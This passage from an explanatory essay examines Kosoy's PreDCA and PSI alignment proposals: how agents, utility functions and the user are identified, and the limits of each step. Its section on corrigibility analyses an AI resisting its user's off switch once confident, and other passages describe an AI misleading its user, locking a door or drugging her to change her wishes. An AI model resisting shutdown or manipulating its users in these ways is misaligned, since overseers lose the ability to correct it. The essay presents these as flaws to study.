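In April 2025, Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removed the requirement by changing the bridge transform. Ogren calls the original version liberal and the new one conservative. The conservative transform starts with the distributions that the liberal one allows and keeps those that leave the most open, in which physics determines no more outputs than the hypothesis requires. It then adds whatever the result needs to be a proper infra-Bayesian belief, including the distributions produced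 by changing outputs that are still open.

In universes with one program and one lamp, the two versions give these probabilities that the program is running:

| | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp always shows the output | 1 | 1 |
| The lamp has the probabilities given earlier | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| The lamp ignores the output | 0 to 1 | 0 |

The AI can now be sure that a program isn't running, so switching off the computer reduces its expected loss from 1 to 0. It can prefer an empty world to a terrible one, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy.

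The revision also gives the AI a reason not to imagine people in too much detail. If it predicts a suffering person so exactly that every reaction is settled, that person's program is running, even if only in the AI's own mind. The AI can still make rough predictions, such as that somebody who hates getting wet would dislike a thunderstorm, without working out each of their thoughts. Ogren warns that too much caution about this might stop the AI from learning, and suggests that the designers may have to let it ignore what happens on one trusted computer.

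The drawback of the conservative transform is that learning something can add possibilities the agent had ruled out. More information should only rule possibilities out, as it always does under the liberal transform. Ogren's counterexample is a universe with a single physical state and a program with two possible outputs. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program definitely isn't running, since nothing physical depends on the output. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the physical state is compatible with no other output, so the agent concludes that the program definitely is running.

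The ignorant agent mistook a lack of evidence for any connection between the program and the world for proof that there was none. When Kosoy and Appel first published the theory, they had considered almost the same way of escaping monotonicity, but they thought it an unsatisfying shortcut and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. It is still unclear whether it does, because nobody has worked out a theory of learning for physicalist agents. Ogren considers this the largest remaining gap, and safety proofs would depend on filling it.

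The revision also causes a problem for the theory's treatment of quantum mechanics, which matters because the AI's hypotheses have to describe a quantum universe. In Kosoy's account, every measurable quantity has a definite value. Each value has its usual quantum probability, but nothing determines how the values are correlated, so the agent assumes the worst case. If running fewer programs is always worse, the worst case is the one with the least computation, and Kosoy believed she could show that this reproduces the normal predictions. An agent that dislikes some programs would have a different worst case, so the argument no longer works as it stands. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which develops the account in detail, describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

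### Whether copies count

Neither version of the theory lets an agent care how many times the universe runs a program. A world with ten identical copies of a happy afternoon is no better than a world with one. Two different people having happy afternoons still count separately, because they are different computations.

Soto objected that the user may not see it this way. Many people feel that ten identical people in pain are worse than one, and PreDCA is supposed to serve the user's values rather than Kosoy's metaphysics. Even if a wiser humanity would eventually agree with her, the AI has to infer its goal from a user who still has this intuition. A utility function that can't represent it may distort the user's values.

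Kosoy's defence is that nobody can say what counts as a copy. Two servers that run the same program in different rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do in the same room. But the number of copies becomes unclear at some point, for example when a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or simply has thicker wires.

This is a strong argument against counting copies by counting hardware, but the user may still care how many copies exist, since people care about plenty of things with vague boundaries, such as friendship. PreDCA could handle some of these cases, because copies that go on to have different experiences become different computations, and people who care about a copy may mostly care about what happens to it next. But if a user values exact repetition, the AI would have no way to represent that part of their values.

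Outsiders have found this hard to assess. According to one reviewer, Kosoy thought only three people in the world fully understood the articles on infra-Bayesianism she wrote with Appel. Soto objected to the ideas behind the definitions, which a reader can question without following the proofs.

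## How PreDCA measures agency and infers a utility function

With the bridge transform, the AI can work out which programs the universe runs, but these include a thermostat's program as well as a person's. The AI still has to find out which programs are agents and what each agent wants. Kosoy proposes that if a program achieves some simple goal much better than chance would, it is probably an agent, and that goal is probably what it wants.

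### Comparing an agent with random policies

Take any utility function *U* and draw policies at random from a fixed distribution. Then

*g*(*U*) = −log₂ (probability that a random policy does at least as well under *U* as the agent's own)

*g* is 1 if half of all random policies do at least as well, and 10 if only one in 1,024 does. Leake's summary of the protocol, *PreDCA*, at first reversed the inequality because Kosoy works with loss functions instead of utility functions. Leake corrected it after a reader noticed.

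A high *g* isn't enough, because everything scores highly under some utility function. A table, for example, does extremely well under one that rewards being exactly that table. Kosoy therefore penalizes a utility function for its Kolmogorov complexity in bits, *K*(*U*). The probability that the agent has the utility function *U* is proportional to 2^(*g*(*U*) − *K*(*U*)).

Suppose somebody offers Alice ten pairs of fruit, and she takes one fruit from each pair. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to do this, and for now each is equally likely. In eight of the pairs one fruit is red, and in the other two both are. Alice always takes a red one. Four of the 1,024 policies do that, since either fruit will do in the two all-red pairs. With invented description lengths, two explanations of her behaviour compare like this:

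| Utility function | *K* | Policies at least as good | *g* | *g* − *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick red things | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Pick exactly this sequence | 20 | 1 | 10 | −10 |

The results differ by 13, so "pick red things" gets 2^13 = 8,192 times as much weight. A program's highest value of *g* − *K* across all utility functions also measures how much of an agent it is.

### The goal of acting exactly as one does

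A reader of Leake's summary asked which distribution the random policies come from. The reader thought that if all policies are equally likely, the AI might infer a utility function that is 1 for acting exactly as the person's brain would and 0 for anything else. An AI with this goal couldn't help its user, because everything the user did would already get the maximum score.

To see when this happens, let *N* be the number of policies, and let *m* be the number that do at least as well as the user under a simple function *S*. Under the copying function *C*, only the user's own policy is good enough. So *g*(*S*) = log₂ *N* − log₂ *m*, while *g*(*C*) = log₂ *N*. The copying function gets more weight if

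log₂ *N* − *K*(*C*) > log₂ *N* − log₂ *m* − *K*(*S*)

which simplifies to

*K*(*C*) < *K*(*S*) + log₂ *m*

In Alice's case the right-hand side is 5 + 2 = 7 and *K*(*C*) is 20, so the simple function is safe.

But *m* grows quickly when people make mistakes. Suppose Alice chooses from 1,000 pairs with one red fruit in each, and takes the wrong fruit 100 times. Every policy with at most 100 mistakes does at least as well as she does, and there are about 2^465 of them. The copying function now gets more weight if its description is shorter than about 470 bits. With 10,000 pairs and the same rate of mistakes, the threshold is about 4,690 bits. The program that produces Alice's choices doesn't get longer as she makes more of them, so the threshold eventually exceeds its length. If she never made a mistake and never had two equally good options, *m* would stay at 1 and this wouldn't happen.

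The problem is worse for real policies, which also specify what to do in histories that never happen. If someone makes 30 decisions in her life and sees one of two things before each, her policy has to specify more than two billion choices, all of which are generated by a program of fixed length.

Copying the person's actions into the utility function as a plain list gains nothing if *K* is measured in bits. With four available actions, each new item on the list adds 2 to both *g* and *K*. Another reader claimed that even a plain list would score higher, because each new action divides the probability by the number of available actions but adds only one symbol to the description, which counts symbols instead of bits. The danger comes from a compact description of everything the person would do, such as a description of their brain.

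### Giving simple policies more weight

The same reader proposed fixing this by drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior. A policy whose shortest program has *k* bits then has a probability of roughly 2^−*k*, so for the copying function, *g* is about the length of the user's own program. The function's description has to contain that program, so *K* is at least about as large, and *g* − *K* is close to zero however long the user lives.

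This corrects another fault of the uniform distribution. Suppose a broken machine always takes the fruit on the left. "Take the left one" might need only 4 bits, and only one of the 1,024 policies does it every time, so *g* − *K* is 10 − 4 = 6. That would make the machine twice as much of an agent as Alice. Under a simplicity prior, always going left is one of the most likely policies, so *g* is only about 4 and *g* − *K* is about zero.

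Alice's own result also falls, because "take the red one" is about as short as a policy as it is as a goal. Her *g* − *K* is therefore also close to zero, and the copying function scores nearly the same as "pick red things". This is reasonable, since picking red fruit takes no skill. Under a simplicity prior, an agent is something that uses a complex policy to achieve a simple goal.

### ADAM

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy developed this into the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. A policy π has the score

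ADAM(π) = the highest value, over all *U* and *M*, of *K*(π′) − *K*(*U*, *M*)

where π′ is the simplest policy that does at least as well as π. *M* is a universal machine, which fixes the simplicity prior that the agent uses as its beliefs about the world, and "doing well" means having a high expected utility under those beliefs. So the AI looks for a pair of wants and beliefs that together explain what the agent does.

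Suppose Alice plays chess. The goal of winning takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the simplest policy that plays as well as she does takes 50,000 (all figures here are invented). Explaining her behaviour as an attempt to win therefore scores the difference, 49,000 bits. Her complete policy, including her taste in openings, takes 60,000 bits to describe. The goal of copying that policy also takes 60,000 bits, so explaining her behaviour by that goal scores zero.

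*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes ADAM as roughly the complexity of the simplest utility function that describes the policy well. This is misleading, because ADAM measures how far the policy's complexity exceeds that of the utility function.

Kosoy lists some properties of the score that are easy to check. A computable policy can't score much more than its own description length, so the score is something like the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. There are policies of any size in which nearly all the bits contribute. AIXI has an infinite score, since no program can match it. Changing the programming language used to measure description lengths changes the score by at most a constant.

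The last property improves on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which adds up an agent's expected reward in every computable environment, weighting each by 2^−*K*. Kosoy objects that the result can depend heavily on the choice of language. The measure also takes the reward as given, so it can be used to assess how well an agent pursues a goal but not to identify which goal the agent has.

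Kosoy gives two other versions of ADAM that compare the agent with randomly drawn policies, as the original *g* does, but she doesn't know whether they agree with ADAM up to a constant. She also conjectures that luck can't create much agency, meaning that if a program uses coin tosses to build a policy, the policy's average score shouldn't be much higher than the program's length. This needs a proof because coin tosses easily produce policies with very long descriptions.

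A more serious problem is that some very capable agents have short descriptions. A program that plays chess by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game is short, although no computer could finish running it. It plays at least as well as Alice, so the simplest policy that matches her is far shorter than 50,000 bits, and she loses most of her score.

A reader of the agenda made this point about agents in general. Some approximations of AIXI work within a limit on computing time, and a short formula can specify an enormous limit. An agent with such a limit may be extremely good at maximizing its utility function and still have a low score. Kosoy agreed that this was important. She expects the version of ADAM that ignores running time to be only a toy model, and wants a realistic version to count the time a policy needs as part of its complexity. Exhaustive search would then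 count as a very complex way to play chess. PreDCA needs this change even if its user isn't a powerful optimizer, because a short program with unlimited time could outdo a person at almost any goal that is easy to state.

### Whether behaviour determines a utility function

Any policy is optimal for the utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can infer what an agent wants from its behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees, because ADAM gives such contrived functions a score of about zero. To infer an agent's goal, she suggests fixing its beliefs and taking the utility functions with the highest or near-highest scores.

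The result may depend on the programming language. For a rock, a difference of a few bits can decide which utility function ranks first, and Kosoy accepts that there is no natural way to say what a rock wants. She expects the answer to be more stable for strong agents. A high score distinguishes playing to win from copying Alice, since the two explanations differ by 49,000 bits, but it doesn't distinguish between two goals that explain the behaviour about equally well and differ in length by a few bits.

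Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change any decision, so no one can tell such functions apart by observing behaviour. Kosoy considered the ideal case, in which the agent is an AIXI, and conjectured that if the same policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then in the neighbourhood of every possible history the functions differ only in these ways.

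Squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1 keeps the same best outcome but changes which gambles the agent takes, so it isn't the counterexample a reader first suggested. Suppose the agent can have an outcome worth 0.6 for certain or toss a coin for an outcome worth 1 or 0. It takes the certain outcome, because the coin toss is worth 0.5 on average. After squaring, the certain outcome is worth 0.36 and the coin toss is still worth 0.5, so the agent tosses the coin.

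The reader's second suggestion worked. If a Go player values some bizarre position at −1.01 instead of −1, and good play never leads to it, the winning strategy stays the same. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was false and gave a simple counterexample, a utility function that matches the original except that it assigns zero to everything that follows an action the agent never takes.

This matters for an AI that is supposed to do better than its user. Suppose Alice never tries to cure her illness because she would fail. Her behaviour fits a utility function that assigns a high value to a cure, but it also fits one that assigns zero to everything that happens after she tries. An AI that could cure her would need to know which function is right.

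Kosoy suggested four ways to repair the conjecture:

- Let the utility function depend only on what the agent observes, not on its actions.
- Restrict it to a technical class that she calls instrumental reward functions.
- Claim only that the two functions agree about what happens when the agent follows its policy. She noted that this may not be enough for an AI that has to improve on the agent.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions that the agent wouldn't take. It isn't clear how to extend this to imperfect agents.

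Another reader found a problem with the first repair. Suppose an agent has two buttons and sees a green or a red light after each press, with green more likely after the first button than after the second. Two possible utility functions are 1 − 2^−*k* and 1 − 3^−*k*, where *k* is the number of green lights before the first red one. Always pressing the first button is best under both, but neither function is a rescaled version of the other. Each green light shrinks the gap between utility and its limit of 1 to half its previous size under the first function and to a third under the second.

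The two functions also rank some gambles that aren't available through the buttons differently. One example is the choice between a certain run of two green lights and a gamble with a 60% chance of an endless run and a 40% chance of a run of one. The first function assigns 0.75 to the certain run and 0.80 to the gamble, while the second assigns them about 0.89 and 0.87. An AI with access to the gamble would have to know which function was the agent's.

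Pressing one button forever is a very simple policy, so its ADAM score is low, but Kosoy introduced her conjecture for agents with an infinite score. The reader suspected that the same problem would arise for those agents but had no example. Kosoy has marked the conjecture as false in her agenda and noted that other versions might be true.

### Bias, habits and conflicting desires

Kosoy points out a dilemma in using this method to help people. The AI can presumably infer a utility function exactly only if the agent is close to perfect, and a perfect agent needs no help. If the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred function may do more harm than the AI's greater skill does good. She hopes to avoid this dilemma by giving the AI an advantage that doesn't depend on the user's mistakes, such as faster computers. The user could then be nearly ideal for someone with a human brain, and the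 AI could still do better.

Real people fall short of that ideal in several ways, and the method handles occasional slips most easily. In the original example with ten pairs, suppose Alice takes one wrong fruit. Now 36 policies do at least as well under "pick red things", so *g* − *K* falls from 3 to about −0.2. "Pick red things, except in the seventh pair" fits all her choices, but if the exception adds 6 bits to *K*, its *g* − *K* is 8 − 11 = −3. The AI therefore gives about seven times as much weight to the explanation in which she made a mistake.

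A regular bias is harder to distinguish from a preference. Suppose Alice chooses between two fruits, one of them red, every day for ten weeks, and takes the red one every day except Sunday. If all policies are equally likely, "pick red things" has a result of about 26. "Pick red things, except on Sundays" has a result of 70 − 11 = 59, so it gets billions of times as much weight. The AI would conclude that she wants something different on Sundays, even if she is only tired.

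ADAM removes this pressure to treat every regularity as a want, but it may not favour the other explanation either. The Sunday exception adds about six bits to both the goal and the simplest policy that achieves it, so the two explanations score about the same. ADAM does better with mistakes that are hard to avoid. Suppose a beginner at chess keeps overlooking threats to her queen. Including those losses in her goal would make its description longer without making her policy any harder to match, provided that no simpler policy plays as well as hers. The AI would then conclude that she wants to win and isn't very good at it.

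This fits Kosoy's view of irrationality. She doubts that all of the research on human biases would replicate, and she argues that people recognize irrational behaviour as irrational and change it once they learn about it. She therefore attributes irrational behaviour to limited time and information, to errors that would vanish with enough learning, or to noise, rather than to people's preferences. Alice's policy includes what she would do after somebody explained her bias to her. But Kosoy's argument seems to require that the formula treat histories containing such an explanation as more revealing than others, and it doesn't.

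Another approach is to include a model of mistakes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes work by Orseau and colleagues (2018), who put a simplicity prior over utility functions and assume that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random. They use this to estimate whether a system is an agent or "just a device". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* derives its own model of behaviour from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible beyond what one knows. A model with random errors can account for occasional slips, but not for what Alice does on Sundays, because that isn't random.

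Weakness of will, as when Cindy smokes but wishes she didn't, raises the question of what counts as behaviour. If her policy consists only of her outward actions, there is much more evidence for the habit than for the wish. Kosoy thinks a later version of ADAM might treat part of a person's inner life as actions and observations too, as if the person were using a computer inside their own head. Cindy's regret would then count as evidence, but Kosoy hasn't said how the AI should weigh it against her smoking.

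Some people's preferences also change predictably with time. Someone may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, but prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow. No single utility function that values money and discounts delay at a constant rate fits both preferences. Other people may be better described as several agents with different desires. Kosoy accepts that the theory may have to be extended for such people, but she wants to understand the simple case first and go beyond it only if it clearly fails, which is a sensible order for the research. She also suggests that the parts of a person might act as one agent, because agents that reason alike can expect one another to cooperate. Cindy is some evidence against this, since she may throw away her cigarettes in the evening and buy more in the morning.

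Kosoy's most general reply to such objections is that anyone who asks whether an AI is good or safe already assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers can use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Her reply is a good reason to keep looking for a person's values, but it doesn't show that the utility function with the highest score is the one that describes them.

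One of Leake's readers gave an example in which it might not be. Let *U*₁ measure happiness by certain chemical states in the brain, and let *U*₂ measure the kind of happiness people would value if they were much wiser. An ordinary person's behaviour probably promotes both about equally well, so *g* is about the same for each. But *U*₁ is probably easier to describe. If *U*₂ takes 40 more bits to describe (an invented figure), *U*₁ gets about a trillion times as much weight. An AI that maximized *U*₁ might put everyone's brain in a vat and keep it supplied with the right chemicals.

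Most people would refuse the vat if somebody offered it, which is a mistake under *U*₁. But *g* compares policies by expected utility, and such an offer is very unlikely in an ordinary life, so the refusal lowers the expected utility of their policies under *U*₁ only slightly, perhaps too little to make up for 40 bits. In 2022 Kosoy suspected that the utility functions of imperfect agents would be somewhat ambiguous, and thought the AI could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by avoiding risks. An arbitrary choice between *U*₁ and *U*₂ could end with everyone in vats, so the AI would have to be cautious enough to avoid any outcome that either function rates as terrible.

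## How PreDCA identifies the user and acts for them

An AI that can find every agent in the universe and infer what each one wants still has to decide which of them to serve. Kosoy first narrows the candidates to precursors, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing.

Suppose Alice, a programmer, starts the AI by pressing a button in her office. Alice, her colleague Bob, her cat and a civilization a hundred light years away are all precursors, because each could have prevented the AI from starting. Alice could have left the button alone, Bob could have deleted the code, the cat could have gnawed through the power cable, and the civilization could have invaded Earth long ago.

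An agent is a precursor under a given hypothesis if it could have followed some policy that would have kept the AI's program from running, even if it was unlikely to follow that policy. A cat that has never touched a cable still counts, because it could have unplugged one and kept the program from running.

The definition leaves out agents that exist only because of what the AI does. Otherwise, the AI could build a robot that is very easy to please and make it the user. When the AI looks for precursors, it makes no assumption about its own policy, so the robot's program doesn't count as running.

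### When the AI's creation is certain

To work out what would have happened if Alice hadn't pressed the button, the AI considers only the cases in its hypothesis where she doesn't press it. This works if the hypothesis leaves her choice open. But if the hypothesis implies that she presses the button, there are no such cases, so the AI can't tell whether it would have existed. Alice would then fail the test for being a precursor, even though she created the AI.

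Kosoy calls these hard counterfactuals. They make sense only where the agent has Knightian uncertainty, meaning it doesn't assign probabilities to the possibilities. An agent can safely treat its own future actions this way, but it can't always treat what someone else did this way.

She considered whether the problem would arise in practice. A hypothesis that determines Alice's choice may need a longer description and so have little weight. If a hypothesis leaves the AI's creation completely open, the AI assumes the worst case, which may be that nobody ever creates it, and then nothing it does makes any difference under that hypothesis. Alice may instead launch the AI only because she expects it to behave in a certain way, in which case its creation depends on its policy and the test works.

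Kosoy's repair, which she calls soft counterfactuals, uses vaguer versions of the hypothesis, called coarsenings. A coarsening allows everything the original allows and more. For example, it might leave open whether Alice presses the button and keep everything else the same. The AI weights all the coarsenings by the simplicity prior, removes the cases in which Alice presses the button, and rescales what remains. The original hypothesis contributes nothing, but the vaguer one still describes an office in which nobody pressed the button and the computer stayed idle, so Alice is a precursor again.

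The result depends on which coarsenings have the most weight. Suppose the coarsening about the button takes 1,000 bits to describe, while "anything can happen" takes 10 (both figures are invented). The second is a coarsening of every hypothesis, and it has 2^990 times as much weight. Under it, the AI might exist whether or not Alice presses the button. A working definition therefore seems to need a way to prefer coarsenings that stay close to the original hypothesis.

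Kosoy later suggested applying the bridge transform twice. The first application finds the programs that the universe runs. The second takes the running of the AI's program as the thing to be explained, the role the lamp played in the small universe with one program, and finds the programs whose outputs affect it. If Alice's program had returned "leave the button alone", the AI's program wouldn't be running, so Alice's program is a cause of its running. Kosoy found this approach more elegant, but there were two natural ways to carry out the step between the applications, and she wasn't sure which was correct. In 2022, one of her main concerns about PreDCA was that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes.

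### Sorting the precursors

In the 2022 version, the AI sorts precursors into three classes. Humans are benign, and the AI serves them. The cat and the distant civilization are irrelevant. Agents that run a simulation to steer the AI are malign, and the AI discards any hypothesis that contains one.

The classes have to be accurate because the civilization may exist, and if it does, a true account of the universe includes it. A classifier that treated every unknown intelligent species as malign would then make the AI discard the true account and act on a false one. Kosoy's short outline of the protocol, taken literally, would have this effect because it discards hypotheses with precursors that are definitely not humans, animals or earlier AIs. Her fuller description avoids this by counting non-human agents as irrelevant if they belong to the AI's real history, but the classifier then has to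 distinguish a civilization that merely exists from one that is running a simulation.

It could use each agent's *g*, the computing resources the agent needs, a rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AIs. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building it, since it would need knowledge from outside computer science. She later told Soto that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary.

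### Finding the person at the keyboard

Even a perfect classifier would leave too many candidates, so the AI would still need a way to pick out Alice. Her great-grandmother could have prevented the AI from existing, as could many other people who died long ago and perhaps some of their hominid ancestors.

Attaching sensors to Alice wouldn't be enough. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that an AI connected to a person's muscles might learn to refer to the sensors instead of the muscles. It is also unclear whether her inputs and outputs are the light on her retinas and the contractions of her muscles, or the electrical signals at the surface of her brain. Recordings of what she has done don't reveal what she would do in other situations. But if the AI finds her as a program in a description of the universe, it gets her whole policy.

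Kosoy's test uses the fact that a user and an AI affect each other quickly. The AI considers what would happen if it took random actions, and measures the mutual information between those actions and what each agent later observes, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. If the AI prints 1,000 random symbols from an alphabet of 32, it produces 5,000 bits. Alice sees every symbol, so her observations contain nearly all of those bits. Bob is next door and hears only a beep at the end of each page, so he gets a few bits at most. The AI can run the same test in the other direction, from an agent's actions to its own observations.

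It then looks for the precursor with the shortest loop, who is, to a first approximation, the user. Alice reads a symbol and types a reply, so the AI's influence returns to it within seconds. Bob hears about the output at lunch and comes in to look, which takes an hour. For the distant civilization, the loop takes at least 200 years, because nothing travels faster than light.

The cat is harder to exclude because it is in the room. Light from the screen reaches its eyes as well as Alice's, and mutual information doesn't depend on whether the cat understands what it sees. The cat can also send information back by walking on the keyboard. Alice's own loop is imperfect too, since the AI can't measure every nerve signal that leaves her brain. Kosoy suggested fixing a time so short that only the user should have completed a loop, then choosing the agent with the most information flowing both ways.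 This would probably select Alice, but keeping the cat out of the room would be safer.

The agenda recommends much the same thing. In its scenario, an AI starts running in a room with its user, who sees all of its output on a terminal while a camera shows the AI much of what the user does. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agents, and that the designers must set the threshold for agency correctly. Otherwise they risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist tests his teleporter without noticing the fly inside and comes out combined with it. Checking the room for flies would partly address Leake's earlier worry that PreDCA might mistake a nearby fly for the user.

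In this version, the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user. If Bob reads over Alice's shoulder from the moment she presses the button, the true hypothesis may contain two users. The AI would then discard it and be left with only false ones. So the designers have to control who is present during the AI's first minutes, much as QACI's designers have to protect Cindy's week.

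### Combining several people's wishes

If the designers want the AI to serve both Alice and Bob, it needs a way to combine their utility functions. It can't simply add them, because doubling all of Bob's numbers would leave his preferences the same but double his influence on the total.

Nash bargaining avoids this problem. It begins with what each person would get if they failed to agree, called the disagreement point, and chooses the option with the highest product of their gains over it. Suppose the AI can build a garden or a library, with these invented gains:

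| | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Library | 5 | 6 | 11 | 30 |

The garden has the higher sum, and the library has the higher product. If Bob's numbers double, the sums become 14 for the garden and 17 for the library, so the library now has the higher sum. The products become 40 and 60, so the library still has the higher product.

The agenda uses Nash bargaining among the possible users that the AI identifies under different hypotheses, rather than among several actual people. The AI first finds the policy with the highest expected utility, using the utility function of the user identified under each hypothesis. It then bargains on behalf of all these users, with that policy as the disagreement point. None of them should expect to do worse than under the first policy, and the AI can make trades that they would have agreed to if they could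 have met.

In 2022 Kosoy also suggested letting the hypotheses vote on a policy, each with a weight equal to its prior probability. The voting method, called a maximal lottery, picks a policy at random, with the odds set so that no other policy would beat the result on average. It uses only rankings, so the scale of the utilities doesn't matter. But a hypothesis with 51% of the weight would always get its user's favourite policy, even if that policy were only slightly better for that user than an alternative and terrible for the users in the other hypotheses.

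Kosoy left the generalization to an actual group "as an exercise to the reader". She speculated that it might not be necessary, because the AI could arrange cooperation between all the agents who could have affected its creation. That would help Bob, and perhaps the distant civilization too. If this cooperation doesn't work, Physicalist Superimitation (PSI) leaves other people as dependent on the chosen user as QACI does.

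### The user before the AI existed

An AI that served Alice's latest wishes could score well by changing them. Suppose she wants a cure for a disease, and the AI has a 30% chance of finding one. It could instead drug her so that she only wants to watch paint dry, which it can arrange with certainty. If it uses the utility function she has after it acts, drugging her has an expected utility of 1 and searching for a cure has 0.3. If it uses the one she had before it could influence her, drugging her has an expected utility of 0, because she would still have the disease.

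Kosoy therefore has the AI serve the earlier Alice. In PreDCA, the drugged Alice doesn't count as a precursor, because she exists only as a result of what the AI did. PSI uses the causal links between Alice and the AI to find the point in her life when the AI begins to affect her, and counts only her life up to then. This still gives the AI her whole policy, because the program that produced her past also determines what she would do in other situations. Several programs may fit that past equally well, and Kosoy expects the AI to choose between them by description length.

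Alice also doesn't send the AI ratings or rewards, so it has no such channel to seize, unlike Yudkowsky's AI with the reward button.

This removes the gain from making Alice easier to please, but it doesn't remove every reason to interfere with her. If she later tries to stop the AI from doing what her earlier self wanted, the AI may do better by misleading her or locking the door. Whether it does so depends on how much the earlier Alice cared about honesty and freedom. Most people care about both a great deal, but the AI has to infer correctly from Alice's policy how much she did.

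### Changing her mind

Alice may come to disagree with her earlier self because she has learned something. If she wanted a dam built and then found out that it would flood a village, the AI can take the village into account without any change to her utility function. But suppose her values change, and she comes to care about fish after a year of thinking about it, though she didn't when she launched the AI. The AI will keep serving the values she had at launch, unless she also wanted, at that time, her later conclusions to count.

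Once the AI is confident that it has found and classified its precursors correctly, it defers to its users only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Kosoy identifies this as a weakness of PreDCA and calls it inherent incorrigibility. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off.

For example, suppose Alice reaches for the off switch. Carrying on is worth 0.9 if the AI has understood her wishes and 0 if it has misunderstood them, while switching off is worth 0.5 either way (these numbers are invented). An AI that is 40% sure it has understood her expects 0.36 from carrying on, so it doesn't resist. One that is 99% sure expects 0.89, so it tries to stop her. Once its confidence passes about 56%, the AI resists even if it has misunderstood her, so Alice is least protected when it is confident and wrong.

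Kosoy replied that corrigibility is so poorly specified that she isn't sure whether the problem has a solution or will disappear once people understand it better. She thought that powerful interpretability tools, which let people see what an AI is computing, would reduce the danger. With such tools, Alice might be able to check whom the AI had identified as its user before it became too confident to accept correction.

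In 2023 she added that corrigibility doesn't seem an especially natural concept, which makes it hard to formalize and therefore hard to build. She was more hopeful about weak versions, such as her Hippocratic principle, which is meant to prevent an AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance. Her argument is a good reason to expect corrigibility to be difficult, but PreDCA still needs it. PreDCA relies on a long series of definitions, and if one is wrong, somebody will need to be able to stop the AI.

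### Locking in present quirks

Soto raised a related worry about people who live after Alice. He accepted that if PreDCA worked, the result wouldn't be crude, because her utility function would include a wish to leave many decisions to future people. But he thought it would still permanently influence the future. People's behaviour reflects systematic biases and habits peculiar to their civilization, and he doubted that even a very capable theory could separate all of them from what people really value. Some of the habits could have awful consequences if an AI preserved them.

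If the protocol had run on a typical European of 1700, it might have inferred that children should work and heretics should be punished. The user might have given up both views after enough reflection, but the AI might treat a regular feature of the user's behaviour as something the user wants, as with Alice's Sundays.

Kosoy answered that she didn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. Soto took her to mean that she wants an AI to maximize her current preferences, which may include the long-term flourishing of humanity. As he understood her, she doesn't think the future has some further potential that matters regardless of her preferences. He thought most effective altruists would disagree, and Kosoy replied that most of them are confused about ethics.

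Her position is consistent. If Alice wants future people to revise her opinions, an AI that serves her will let them. If she doesn't, she has no reason of her own to regret that they can't. But this assumes the AI has inferred her preferences correctly, which Soto doubted. The argument also gives Bob no reason to accept the result if the AI follows only Alice's preferences.

### What Physicalist Superimitation changed

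Superimitation means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals much better than that agent does. The 2023 specification of PSI is simpler than that of PreDCA. Under each hypothesis, the AI identifies all agents, finds the user among them, and infers the user's utility function. PSI has no separate steps for finding or classifying precursors. The causal loop seems to replace both steps, because it has to exist early in the AI's history, which rules out a robot that the AI builds later.

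Kosoy considered giving the AI more actions and observations than its user, as well as faster computers, and translating the user's utility function to fit the additional actions and observations. But if that function is about the user's own experiences, the AI might give itself the experience of enjoying a meal while the user goes hungry. Kosoy hoped that a utility function about the world instead of observations would solve this. She still preferred faster computers, since extra actions and observations alone might leave the AI too weak to compete with others.

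Researchers would also have to prove that the AI is aligned, which the agenda defines as maximizing the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. Kosoy argues that this is compatible with the example of Fred, whose mistaken beliefs a helpful AI shouldn't adopt, because the AI starts with the user's beliefs but sees more evidence. Fred gives a probability of 0.7 to the diamond being in box A. Suppose the AI starts with the same probability, then observes something 20 times more likely if the diamond is in box B. Its probability for box B rises to about 0.9, so it takes box B. Fred would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, so by his own beliefs he should want an AI that works this way.

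PSI left open what kind of agent the user is. Alice may be a physicalist agent or a cartesian one, like AIXI, which gives its own viewpoint a special place. If she is cartesian, the AI could use a new theory that does the same for her viewpoint, but Kosoy had only a rough sketch of one. The AI could also remain physicalist and translate her utility function, but in the original theory the translation would lose any preference for a program not to run. Ogren's revision in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers a way to avoid that loss, which a note since added to the agenda describes as seemingly satisfactory.

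### Computational superimitation

According to other notes in the agenda, Kosoy now calls PSI "computational superimitation" (COSI) and infra-Bayesian physicalism "formal computational realism". The notes present COSI as a new name for the same protocol, and Kosoy and Appel don't appear to have published a separate specification. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated funding proposal for their research group CORAL (Computational Rational Agents Laboratory), still uses the old name and calls the protocol "one candidate approach". The group's main topics in the proposal are learning, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions between agents, which are foundations for such a protocol, not refinements of it.

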